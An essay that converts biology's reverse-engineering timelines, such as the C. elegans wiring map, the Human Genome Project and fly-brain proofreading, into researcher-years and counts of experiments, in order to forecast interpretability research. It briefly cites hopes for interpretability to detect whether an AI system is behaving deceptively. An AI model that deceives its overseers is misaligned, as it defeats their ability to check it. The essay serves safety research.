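# Converting biological reverse-engineering timescales into researcher effort, experiments and cost for comparison with AI interpretability

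## Why years in biology cannot be compared directly with years in AI research

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing system's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. Biologists have been doing this with cells and nervous systems for well over a century. Interpretability researchers have been doing it for a little over a decade with artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems. People use biology's longer record to forecast progress in interpretability, usually arguing that interpretability will take decades because biology took decades to explain quite small systems.

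A span of years leaves out most of what determines how long research takes. Thirty years could mean two people with a microscope or a thousand people with robots. To apply the figure to another field, one has to convert it into researcher-years (one person working full time on research for one year), experiments and money, and then convert those back into years using the new field's numbers.

### Neurons, features, circuits

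Neural networks need reverse engineering because nobody designs their internal workings, and training produces a working network without an explanation of how it works. Engineers start with random values for the parameters, the numbers that describe a network's connections, and a training algorithm adjusts those values slightly after each attempt at a task. A language model goes through trillions of attempts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

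A neuron in a brain is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. In an artificial network, a neuron is a small calculation that outputs one number, called its activation. For example, InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has a neuron whose activation rises when the picture contains a car. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists drew one for the nematode worm, which has roughly 300 neurons.

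The examples for the remaining terms come from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that each appear to stand for one concept. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. A circuit is a set of features or neurons and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. If someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

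To intervene is to deliberately change one or more parts and measure the effect. When the researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Neuroscientists also intervene, with electrodes or with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off.

The end point of reverse engineering is harder to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. By its definition, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a far more distant goal than, say, editing one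 fact, so a forecast in years depends heavily on which goal the forecaster has in mind.

### Who uses the comparison

People who compare AI interpretability to biology mostly want to convey how hard interpretability is. In *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, an AFP story carried by ABS-CBN, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that understanding an entire language model was "somewhat analogous" to fully understanding the human brain, which neuroscientists have yet to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, made the same comparison in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He granted that researchers have "perfect access to model internals" but still worried that fully reverse-engineering a superhuman system would be intractable, as it might be for the brain.

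In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that "digital neuroscience" could fail by staying about as hard to learn from as human neuroscience. He expected researchers to manage at least "basic mind-reading", such as telling whether a system is behaving deceptively, if they had several decades before AI transforms the world. If they had less than one decade, he put the chance at around 50/50.

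*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this inference most fully. It treats biology as the best reference class for large networks and uses the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a warning. The essay argues that the project failed because brains are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it. Gene editing is its more hopeful example, because geneticists learned to make some predictions through immense trial and error. The essay expects easier access to data to bring only "a moderate increase in the rate" of progress over neuroscience.

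Optimists about AI interpretability also compare it with biology, but they expect their own field to progress faster. Amodei, who would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, invites neuroscientists to switch fields because data on artificial networks are much easier to collect. Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, made a similar appeal at a neuroscience conference in 2026.

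People who compare the two fields are often arguing about different things. Some make claims about speed, meaning how much a researcher gets done in a year, while others make claims about difficulty, meaning how much there is to do. Both can be true, and a completion date can't be estimated from either one alone.

### Olah's list

The standard statement about speed is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), in which Olah listed the ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's:

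- He can record how every neuron responds to as many stimuli as he likes, often millions. A neuroscientist reaches a limited number of cells and has a limited choice of which. Olah's recordings contain no noise, the small ones take almost no time, and if he missed something he can go back to the same neurons and find them unchanged.
- He has the connectome, and the weights as well. Even a complete biological connectome leaves open whether a given connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.
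- Many artificial neurons are copies of each other. Designers of image networks make neurons at different positions share the same weights, which often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early vision of InceptionV1 at about 1,000.
- He can generate an image from random noise so that it excites a chosen neuron strongly. Anything in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron respond more, which helps to tell a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears that usually come attached to dog heads.
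- He can switch off any neuron, force it to a chosen value, or edit single connections.
- Everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in another lab's animal will never record from it, and the other lab will soon lose it too.

As a bonus he mentions that he has no ethics board to deal with. That saves calendar time even when it saves no labour.

Nearly all of these advantages make the work faster. Only the copied neurons reduce how much there is to study, and that advantage looks smaller for language models than it did for image networks. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Nobody is going to study that many one at a time by hand, as Olah proposed to do with his 1,000 neurons.

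Olah admits he knows little about neuroscience, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of his conference talk, accepts the technical part of his comparison: researchers can freeze and reset a language model, and can run orders of magnitude more tests on it than any graduate student could on a mouse.

But more tests do not guarantee proportionally more understanding. Researchers sometimes have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then find that they can alter its knowledge of the concept by editing somewhere else. Quanta Magazine also describes "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. Seeing little change after removing a part therefore does not show that the part was unimportant. Olah's list shows that interventions are easy to run,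 but not how much each one reveals.

### How hard is the target?

One argument from the history of neuroscience suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than current neural networks. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward and influences what the rat does. Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963. The argument compares Olds and Milner's working conditions to a thought experiment in which aliens give researchers a collection of AI systems, ranging from about as smart as a rat to about as smart as a person. Each system is unique, and nobody can copy, pause or rerun it. Researchers have only 1960s technology and can insert at most ten electrodes, all much larger than the circuits they touch. Most people would expect them to learn very little. Since roughly the same conditions were enough for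 Olds and Milner's discovery, the argument concludes that brains must be a good deal more interpretable than current networks, and that engineers ought to be able to build more interpretable networks than they do.

This claim about difficulty is useful because it shows that some control over a system can come long before an explanation of it. It is weaker as evidence about explanation, since Olds and Milner learned where to put the electrode without learning how the brain computes reward. Language models have since become steerable by the same coarse standard, for example by turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

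The best-known pessimistic case is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published in AI Frontiers in May 2025. Part of the essay is about difficulty. It compares neural networks to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation of about a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Their doubt seems fair, but a paragraph is an odd standard, since biologists know a great deal about liver cells without being able to explain one in a paragraph.

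The rest of their case is a track record. They go through a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the network, barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences.
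- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders, a technique for extracting features, lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind moved the work down its list of priorities.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list is strong evidence that these particular methods fell short, but it has the same gap as the inference from biology when used to estimate how long interpretability will take. They give the input as years, talent and "millions of dollars", and don't count researchers or experiments. A decade of meagre results could mean that the task is enormous, or that it is normal but few people worked on it. The months spent on Chinchilla come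 closest to a measurement of speed, but the number of people is missing there too.

The most pessimistic claims about difficulty come from complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* treats as folklore the idea that full observation and control of networks offer a shortcut to understanding them. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay for neuroscientists, reports the central result that a comprehensive account of a circuit can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible subsets to silence, and twenty have about a million. If researchers had to try them all, a laboratory that became a thousand times faster could study only ten more neurons in the same time, and none of the advantages on Olah's list would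 offset that growth. But this is the worst case, and researchers traced a model's steps from Dallas to Austin without testing every subset of its components.

The same distinction reveals a weak step in *The limited upside of interpretability*, which draws a conclusion about rate from a premise about difficulty, that networks are irreducible. If networks are entirely irreducible, working faster will never lead to a full understanding of them. If some parts are reducible, full access could speed up work on those parts by a lot or a little, and the premise gives no reason to expect a "moderate" speedup.

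### Putting speed and difficulty in one formula

The two kinds of claim meet in a simple identity:

calendar time = work required / (staffing × output per researcher-year)

Work required can be measured in any suitable unit, such as interventions, as long as output is measured in the same unit. Staffing is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE provides one researcher-year per year. Claims about difficulty concern the work required, which is the numerator, while Olah's advantages mostly raise output per researcher-year, which is in the denominator. Staffing matters just as much, but hardly anyone in this debate mentions it.

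Here are two invented projects that both took 30 years:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 30 years | 30 years |
| Staffing | 2 FTE | 40 FTE |
| Researcher-years | 60 | 1,200 |
| Interventions per researcher-year | 50 | 2,500 |
| Total interventions | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |

Project B involved a thousand times as much experimental work as Project A. Counting researcher-years alone would show a 20-fold difference and leave out the 50-fold difference in experimental work per researcher-year. At their own rates, B's team would complete A's 3,000 interventions in about eleven days, and A's team would need 30,000 years to complete B's.

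The eleven-day figure ought to look suspicious, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks are comparable in size. Because the identity is linear, a task ten times larger takes ten times as long, and "explaining" a worm and "explaining" a language model may differ by much more than a factor of ten. The second is that the goal is the same. Nanda once hoped for full reverse engineering but has since given up on it. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, describes a more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. A biological case that ended in a full explanation would overstate the work needed to reach that aim.

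The other assumption is that the chosen unit measures what limited progress. Suppose Project A spent most of its thirty years waiting for a better microscope, or for somebody to have the right idea. Then the number of interventions was not what limited progress, and B's faster team would have had to wait too.

A conversion therefore starts with choosing biological cases, dating their start and finish, and counting the researcher-years, experiments and money each one took. The next task is to find the step that held each case back. It makes sense to divide the totals by interpretability's staffing and output only after this work is done. The resulting range of dates can then be checked against what the field has already explained.

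## Choosing the cases and dating their start and finish

Each duration in the comparison with biology depends on the chosen start and finish dates. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons, is a favourite example, and reasonable choices of these dates give durations from 15 years to more than 60.

### Three finish lines for the worm

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, wanted an animal simple enough to show how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. He proposed to "tame a small metazoan organism" in a letter of 5 June 1963, quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner requested his first culture of the worm that same year.

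Mapping the worm's wiring required photographing thousands of very thin slices under an electron microscope and following every neuron from slice to slice. In 1969 Brenner hired John White, a new physics graduate, to do the tracing by computer. The computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the work, so White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, traced the neurons by hand, with coloured numbers on large paper prints. The manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984, but it was 350 pages over the limit and the map did not appear until 1986. Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival to completion, and publication came 23 years after Brenner's letter.

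The map's finish date also depends on the standard used. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, White's group pieced together the 1986 map from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described a major gap that had remained in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerves along the worm's belly. Another group published new maps of both sexes in 2019 and corrected earlier errors. If the map has to be complete and correct, one could fairly date its finish to 2019, 56 years after the work began.

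A stricter criterion for finishing is that researchers can explain a behaviour. Stroking a worm's tail with an eyebrow hair makes it move forward, and stroking its head makes it back away. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston noticed some neurons just under the skin that looked like touch receptors. When they killed these neurons with a laser, the worm stopped responding to the hair. The wiring explained the direction of movement, because touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forward and those in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backward. Researchers had this explanation by the mid-1980s, about as early as they had the map.

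Most other behaviours turned out to be harder. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits underlying behaviour are still incompletely described after decades of research. The functions of 26 of the 46 classes of interneuron, the neurons that mainly link other neurons, were still largely unknown.

The most demanding finish point is a model that predicts the whole animal's behaviour. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) define success as a working model that reproduces the worm's behaviour, including its variability, under a range of conditions, stimuli and disturbances. They think researchers could build one by perturbing every neuron, but concede that nobody can yet simulate an entire nervous system.

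The wiring map did not lead to such a model because it leaves out too much. Karbowski (2019) explains in *Deciphering neural circuits for C. elegans behavior by computations and perturbations* that researchers did not know whether the synapses of most of the worm's neurons excite or inhibit, and knew little about how single neurons respond. The same wiring also produces many different behaviours, depending on what the worm senses and what its neurons are already doing.

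People tried to model the worm anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues list a 1991 model of its locomotion, a comprehensive model planned in the late 1990s but never built, and a 2005 simulation of motor control that used machine learning to fill in missing measurements. OpenWorm, the best-known effort, started in 2011 as an open, community-driven project to simulate the animal from its ion channels up to its movements. Its simulation can produce basic crawling. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the simulated neurons to the simulated body and not back, and many of the ion-channel parameters are guesses based on other species. In 2015 Stephen Larson, the project's coordinator, told CNN that it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way".

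Later work has made progress but has not finished the task. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that joins simulated neurons to a body in a simulated environment, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement, but according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), it includes only 136 of the 302 neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts the worm's motion from recordings of its neurons. Because each experiment captures only some of the neurons, the model treats them as independent of each other for any given behaviour, which leaves out the interactions that a reverse engineer wants to explain.

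Better data would help. Zanichelli and colleagues say the best recordings cover roughly half of the worm's neurons. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter that argues for building a whole-worm model, adds that existing datasets are too small and come from different worms. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which still uses OpenWorm's software, lists the lack of complete biological ground truth among the central barriers to large neural simulations.

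The same history therefore yields all of these durations:

| What counts as finished | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | White's arrival, 1969 | Manuscript, 1984 | 15 |
| Wiring map | Brenner's letter, 1963 | Publication, 1986 | 23 |
| One behaviour explained (touch) | Brenner's letter, 1963 | Mid-1980s | About 22 |
| Circuits for all behaviours | Brenner's letter, 1963 | Unfinished in 2024 | 61 so far |
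| Predictive model of the whole worm | Brenner's letter, 1963 | Unfinished in 2026 | 63 so far |
| Predictive model of the whole worm | Published map, 1986 | Unfinished in 2026 | 40 so far |
| Predictive model of the whole worm | OpenWorm's launch, 2011 | Unfinished in 2026 | 15 so far |

The number 15 appears twice, once for a success and once for a project that is far from finished. The start could also be dated earlier than 1963. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* refers to "a century of investigation" into the nematode's nervous system, which would put the start before the First World War.

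The wiring map is the wrong end point for a comparison with interpretability, because interpretability researchers start with the full wiring. The 15 and 23 years measure work they never have to do. Explaining the touch response is much closer to tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. The whole-worm model corresponds to the far more distant goal of predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Nobody has completed such a model for any animal with a nervous system, so biology can supply only a minimum time for that goal.

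### The genome and interpretability

The Human Genome Project's finish date is similarly ambiguous. The project started in 1990 and its leaders announced completion in 2003, so people often cite it as a 13-year success. That sequence still had gaps, and a gap-free one came out only in 2022, after 32 years.

Both dates concern reading the genome. Reverse engineering it would mean knowing what the genes do, which is far from finished. The New York Times (2018) reported that about 5,400 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes had never been the subject of a dedicated paper. The number comes from *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018), which also extended the recent trend linearly and estimated that researchers would need at least five more decades to study all genes sufficiently. That puts the finish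 no earlier than 2068, or 78 years after the start. A new method could change the trend, but 13 years is still the wrong figure for how long it takes to understand the genome.

Interpretability's start date depends just as much on which work is counted as the beginning. It could be 2014, around the time researchers began to visualise what the neurons in image networks respond to; 2020, when Olah and his colleagues set out a programme for taking image networks apart circuit by circuit; or 2021, when researchers at Anthropic applied that approach to the kind of network behind language models. In 2026 the field is therefore 12, 6 or 5 years old. For the same achievements, its average progress per year is 2.4 times as fast if it is 5 years old as if it is 12.

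No start date is correct in itself, but both fields should at least start with the same kind of event. If the worm project starts with Brenner's letter, which stated an ambition, interpretability should start with the first announcement of a similar ambition, in 2014 or earlier. Starting instead with White's arrival, when somebody took on the tracing as his job, requires finding the equivalent event in interpretability. Counting effort instead of years makes this choice less important, since early years in which hardly anyone worked on the problem add few researcher-years.

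### How cases get into the sample

Even with perfect dates, an author still has to choose which histories to study. The ones that come to mind are an unrepresentative sample, for several reasons.

In December 2010, New Scientist published an estimate that P versus NP, the question of whether problems with quickly checkable solutions are also quick to solve, had about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. The estimate was based on how long 18 other mathematical problems had taken to solve. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, recount a reader's objection that the list included only solved problems. A problem that takes 300 years cannot get onto such a list until the 300 years are over, so the list favours quick problems. An author who cites the genetic code (1961 to 1966) to show how fast biology can move makes the same mistake.

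Pessimists do the opposite and cite notorious failures. The 2021 post *Whole Brain Emulation*, on the forum LessWrong, discusses David Dalrymple, who was working on a simulation of the worm at MIT in 2011. He gave 76% odds that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014, and 99.8% that one would exist by January 2020. None existed by either date, and the post presents the decade as bad news for anyone who hopes to simulate larger brains.

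Dalrymple's story illustrates overconfidence well, but it is weaker evidence of how long the task takes, because he left the project in 2012 and wasn't working on it for most of the decade in the story. He later said that a million dollars of seed funding would have kept him from cancelling it. The usual neuroscience example of slow progress, how the retina detects the direction of movement, has been under study since the early 1960s and is also famous partly because it has been slow.

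Biologists also choose organisms because they are easy to study. Brenner decided that the fruit fly's nervous system, with about 100,000 neurons, was too complex. He then searched the zoological literature for an animal about a millimetre long with convenient genetics and some interesting behaviour. *C. elegans* was nearly rejected because the first specimen gave poor images. That specimen later turned out to be a dauer larva, a dormant form with a tough skin. Brenner asked for a second attempt because the worm suited him so well in other ways, but if the adult had looked just as bad, people would now be citing a different animal.

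Because the worm was chosen for its convenience, its durations probably understate how long an average nervous system would take. Haspel and colleagues complain that most research on neural circuits uses mice, whose brains are among the more complicated ones. A sample drawn from mouse research is therefore harder than one drawn from worm research. Interpretability researchers also choose for convenience when they study small networks, but someone who needs to know whether a particular commercial model is safe has to study that model, however inconvenient it is.

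Even within one organism, researchers keep returning to the same parts. Stoeger and colleagues report that the literature concentrates on about 2,000 of the 19,000 human genes. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. They could predict fairly well how many papers a gene would attract from properties such as its length and the amount of its RNA and protein in cells (the rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64). These properties made a gene easy to work on in the 1980s and 1990s but are poor guides to its medical importance.

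Even with better instruments, researchers still tend to write about genes that are already well studied. Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked at 148 studies that measured gene activity across the whole genome. These studies found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, which were the well-studied ones. Anyone who uses published work to estimate how long it takes to understand a gene is therefore mostly learning about genes that were easy to work with and had many people studying them.

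The last source of bias arises even when nobody has favourites, because long projects are overrepresented among those under way at any time. Suppose a field starts two projects every year, one that will take 5 years and one that will take 50. After 50 years, 5 short projects and 50 long ones will be under way. Long projects will then make up 91% of current projects, although half of all the projects ever started were short. The average project lasts 27.5 years, but the average project under way lasts about 46. In neuroscience, the worm's touch response stopped being an open problem four decades ago, so a survey of current projects would miss it but include the unfinished whole-worm model.

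### One history, two forecasts

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree on every date in the history of worm research, and both assume that interpretability will take as long as the worm did. The optimist treats the wiring map as the finish, which took 15 years, and starts interpretability in 2014, so the field should finish in 2029. The pessimist treats a predictive model as the finish, which has taken 63 years so far, and starts interpretability in 2021, so the field cannot finish before 2084. Their forecasts differ by at least 55 years because they chose different finishes for the worm and different start dates for interpretability.

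If an optimist and a pessimist each keep choosing cases that fit their view, adding more cases will make both more confident but will not settle their disagreement. The optimist will remember the genetic code and the 2003 announcement that the Human Genome Project was complete, and the pessimist will remember the retina and the thousands of genes that nobody has studied.

### Sampling frames and unfinished cases

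The remedy is to write down a sampling frame, the full list of cases from which the examples will come, before looking at any durations. An old list works best. A neuroscience textbook from 1980, for example, names many things that its authors hoped somebody would explain, and they could not have known which ones would go quickly. The forecaster then takes every question on the list, or a random selection, and settles a few rules in advance:

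- what event starts the clock, such as the first person working on the question full time;
- what result stops it, such as a circuit that correctly predicts the effect of removing its parts;
- the date on which the count closes;
- what to do with questions that everyone abandoned.

Drawing cases from textbook lists of questions that were open in 1980 prevents an author from picking only successes or only famous failures. It also avoids over-representing long-running questions, as long as cases enter the sample when work on them starts. Questions that were already 40 years old in 1980 need care, because equally old questions that somebody had solved by then are not on the lists. The usual correction is to count such a case only from the age it had reached in 1980. Using textbook lists does little to reduce the bias towards organisms that are easy to work with, because textbook authors prefer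 them too.

Many cases on a representative list will be unfinished. Statisticians call these cases censored because only their minimum duration is known. For example, a project that has run for 40 years without finishing has a duration of at least 40 years. Leaving such cases out biases the result towards short durations. Treating their current age as their final duration does too, but less severely.

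The standard method for dealing with them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It goes through the durations from shortest to longest. Each time a case finishes, it asks what fraction of the cases still open at that age finished then, and it reduces the estimated share of open cases by that fraction. In symbols,

S(t) = the product, over all finishing times tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where S(t) is the estimated share still open after t years, dᵢ is the number of cases that finish at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. An unfinished case counts in nᵢ for as long as someone has observed it and then drops out. It never counts as a finish.

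Of eight invented cases, four finished after 4, 9, 15 and 36 years, and the other four are still open after 12, 20, 40 and 60 years.

| Years since start | What happens | Cases under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One finishes | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 9 | One finishes | 7 | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 12 | Observation of one open case ends | 6 | 0.75 |
| 15 | One finishes | 5 | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60 |
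| 20 | Observation of one open case ends | 4 | 0.60 |
| 36 | One finishes | 3 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |
| 40 | Observation of one open case ends | 2 | 0.40 |
| 60 | Observation of one open case ends | 1 | 0.40 |

The median is the age at which the share of cases still open falls to one half or below, which here is 36 years. Counting only the four finished cases gives a mean of 16 years and a median of 12, both less than half of 36, even though the numbers used are accurate. Treating the open cases as if they had finished today gives a mean of 24.5 years.

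With eight cases, though, the median of 36 years depends on a single project that finished when only three were left under observation. If that project were still open too, the curve would never fall below 0.60, and the forecaster could report only that the median is more than 60 years, which may well be the right answer for whole-organism models.

The method also assumes that a case that drops out had the same prospects as the others still open at that age. This is reasonable when a case drops out because the count closed, but less so when a project is abandoned. If a team runs out of money, as Dalrymple said he did, the reason it stopped may have little to do with how hard the task is. If a team gives up because the task looks hopeless, treating the project as an ordinary unfinished case makes the estimate too short.

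### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried this on mathematical conjectures (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It kept the open conjectures in the sample and used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to calculate the share still open a given number of years after being proposed. The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234.

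Bergal acknowledges that including open conjectures does not correct for how conjectures get onto Wikipedia. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. A conjecture may also be famous because it was so hard, which would make the estimate too long. Few data points cover the last hundred years of the curve. The result describes notable conjectures, and Bergal offers it as a possible starting point for open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

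Hisano and Sornette had used the same source eight years earlier, in response to the New Scientist estimate. Their sample had 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open, and the simplest model that fitted gave a mean of 100 years to a proof. AI Impacts rounds its own result to "about 100 years", but that figure is a half-life, which in an exponential distribution is about 69% of the mean. Hisano and Sornette's mean therefore corresponds to a half-life of about 69 years, and Bergal's half-life to a mean of about 169. The two estimates, both careful and based on similar lists, differ by a factor of 1.7.

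Hisano and Sornette's list also seemed to lack many conjectures that had taken between a few years and a few decades to solve, presumably because a conjecture that is solved quickly rarely becomes famous. Their data matched the theory better once they dropped conjectures solved in under 20 years. They concluded that the data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable for a firm result, which seems right.

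Hisano and Sornette nevertheless offered a best guess of 41% for a solution to P versus NP by 2024. An exponential distribution with a mean of 100 years gives 41% for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But they were writing in 2012, when they already knew that the first 41 years had produced no proof. For the remaining 12 years, the same distribution gives about 11%. Any forecast based on durations, including one for interpretability, has to exclude the years that have already passed without a solution.

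Their other difficulty was that the number of mathematicians kept growing. They had no count, so they used world population as a stand-in, and it grew nearly fourfold over the twentieth century. If the attention each conjecture received grew with the profession, a conjecture that stayed open through the 1990s withstood three to four times as much work in that decade as one that stayed open through the 1890s. But they estimated that the number of new conjectures grew at about the same rate, so the attention each one received may hardly have changed. The dates are consistent with both possibilities, and only a count of the people who worked on each problem could show which is right.

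## Counting researcher-years

Biology and interpretability have better staffing records than mathematics. Three methods convert those records into researcher-years: adding up logged hours, multiplying the number of people by the number of years, and dividing spending by a researcher's wage. Their results for the same project can differ by a factor of more than 40.

### Hours, heads and money

Logged hours are the best evidence when a project consists of many similar tasks and somebody has timed them. Mapping a fruit fly's brain is one of the few biology projects like this. Software traces the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Each correction takes about a minute, and the project's database records it.

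For a whole field, a headcount is often the only figure available. It is much less reliable, because people also spend time on other things. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, which presents a map of a male fly's nervous system, reports that 29 expert proofreaders worked on it over three years. Multiplying the two gives 87 person-years, but the paper estimates 44.

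The gap is far wider for FlyWire, the project that mapped the brain of a female fly. SciTechDaily reports that it involved 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories. FlyWire started in 2019 and published its map in 2024, so a naive headcount gives 287 × 5 = 1,435 person-years. Proofreading took an estimated 33 person-years. Most of these people were neuroscientists who corrected the neurons they cared about and spent the rest of their time on other work. Sung Soo Kim, for example, told The Transmitter that he trained his students to trace the neurons that feed the fly's internal compass (*Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists*). *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) reports that more than 200 contributors made over 100 corrections each. At the project's average speed, 100 corrections take a little over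 two hours.

The 33 person-years are less than the total effort that went into the map because they exclude the microscopy, the software, the naming of cell types and the training of proofreaders. Each proofreader practised on more than 200 cells before the professional team let them work on the real data.

Spending is the fallback when nobody recorded hours or staff, as is common for older biology. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), because they needed comparable measures of research effort for fields as different as computer chips and crops. They divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers in the same year. Summed over a project, the method is

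researcher-years = the sum, over all years t, of (spending in year t / wage in year t)

Converting spending into researcher-years requires dividing each year's spending by what a researcher cost that year. Suppose a project spent $1 million in 1970, when a researcher cost $20,000, and another $1 million in 2020, when a researcher cost $100,000. It paid for 50 researcher-years in 1970 and 10 in 2020, or 60 in all. Dividing the total of $2 million by the 2020 cost would give only 20. Adjusting for consumer prices would not fix this, because researchers' pay has risen faster than prices, so a budget that only keeps up with inflation pays for fewer researchers over time.

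Dividing a project's cost by wages also counts spending on equipment as researcher time. *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*, a Wired article, reports that the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a fly's brain, took 12 years and at least $40 million. At an assumed $100,000 per researcher-year, that is 400 researcher-years, eight times the proofreading labour. Some of the difference comes from people the proofreading estimate leaves out, such as programmers, and some from the cost of microscopes. Bloom and his colleagues accept this because they count buying machines in place of people as effort too. But a wage-based figure for biology should never be compared with a headcount for interpretability, where much of the money is spent on chips.

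### What one fly neuron takes

The software that traces neurons makes two kinds of mistake. It joins pieces of different neurons, or it leaves one neuron in several pieces. Proofreaders cut the false joins and then look for where the loose fragments belong.

Dorkenwald and colleagues are open about how rough their estimate is. They timed 29,135 proofreading tasks and found that corrections took longer in tasks that needed only a few of them. The work had gone in two rounds, one over whole cells and another over smaller segments with few errors, so they calculated an average for each kind of task and then averaged the two. This gave 79 seconds per correction. The version of the map that they published required 3,013,513 corrections, so

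3,013,513 × 79 seconds ≈ 66,100 hours ≈ 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours

If the average is off by ten seconds, the total shifts by about four person-years. With a 1,600-hour working year, the same work comes to 41 person-years.

An independent check gives about 22 person-years, lower than the estimate of 33. The Transmitter reports that each neuron needed about 19 minutes of proofreading, a figure from a 2021 paper on the FlyWire platform. For 139,255 neurons, that is about 44,100 hours. The estimate of 33 person-years implies 28 minutes per neuron.

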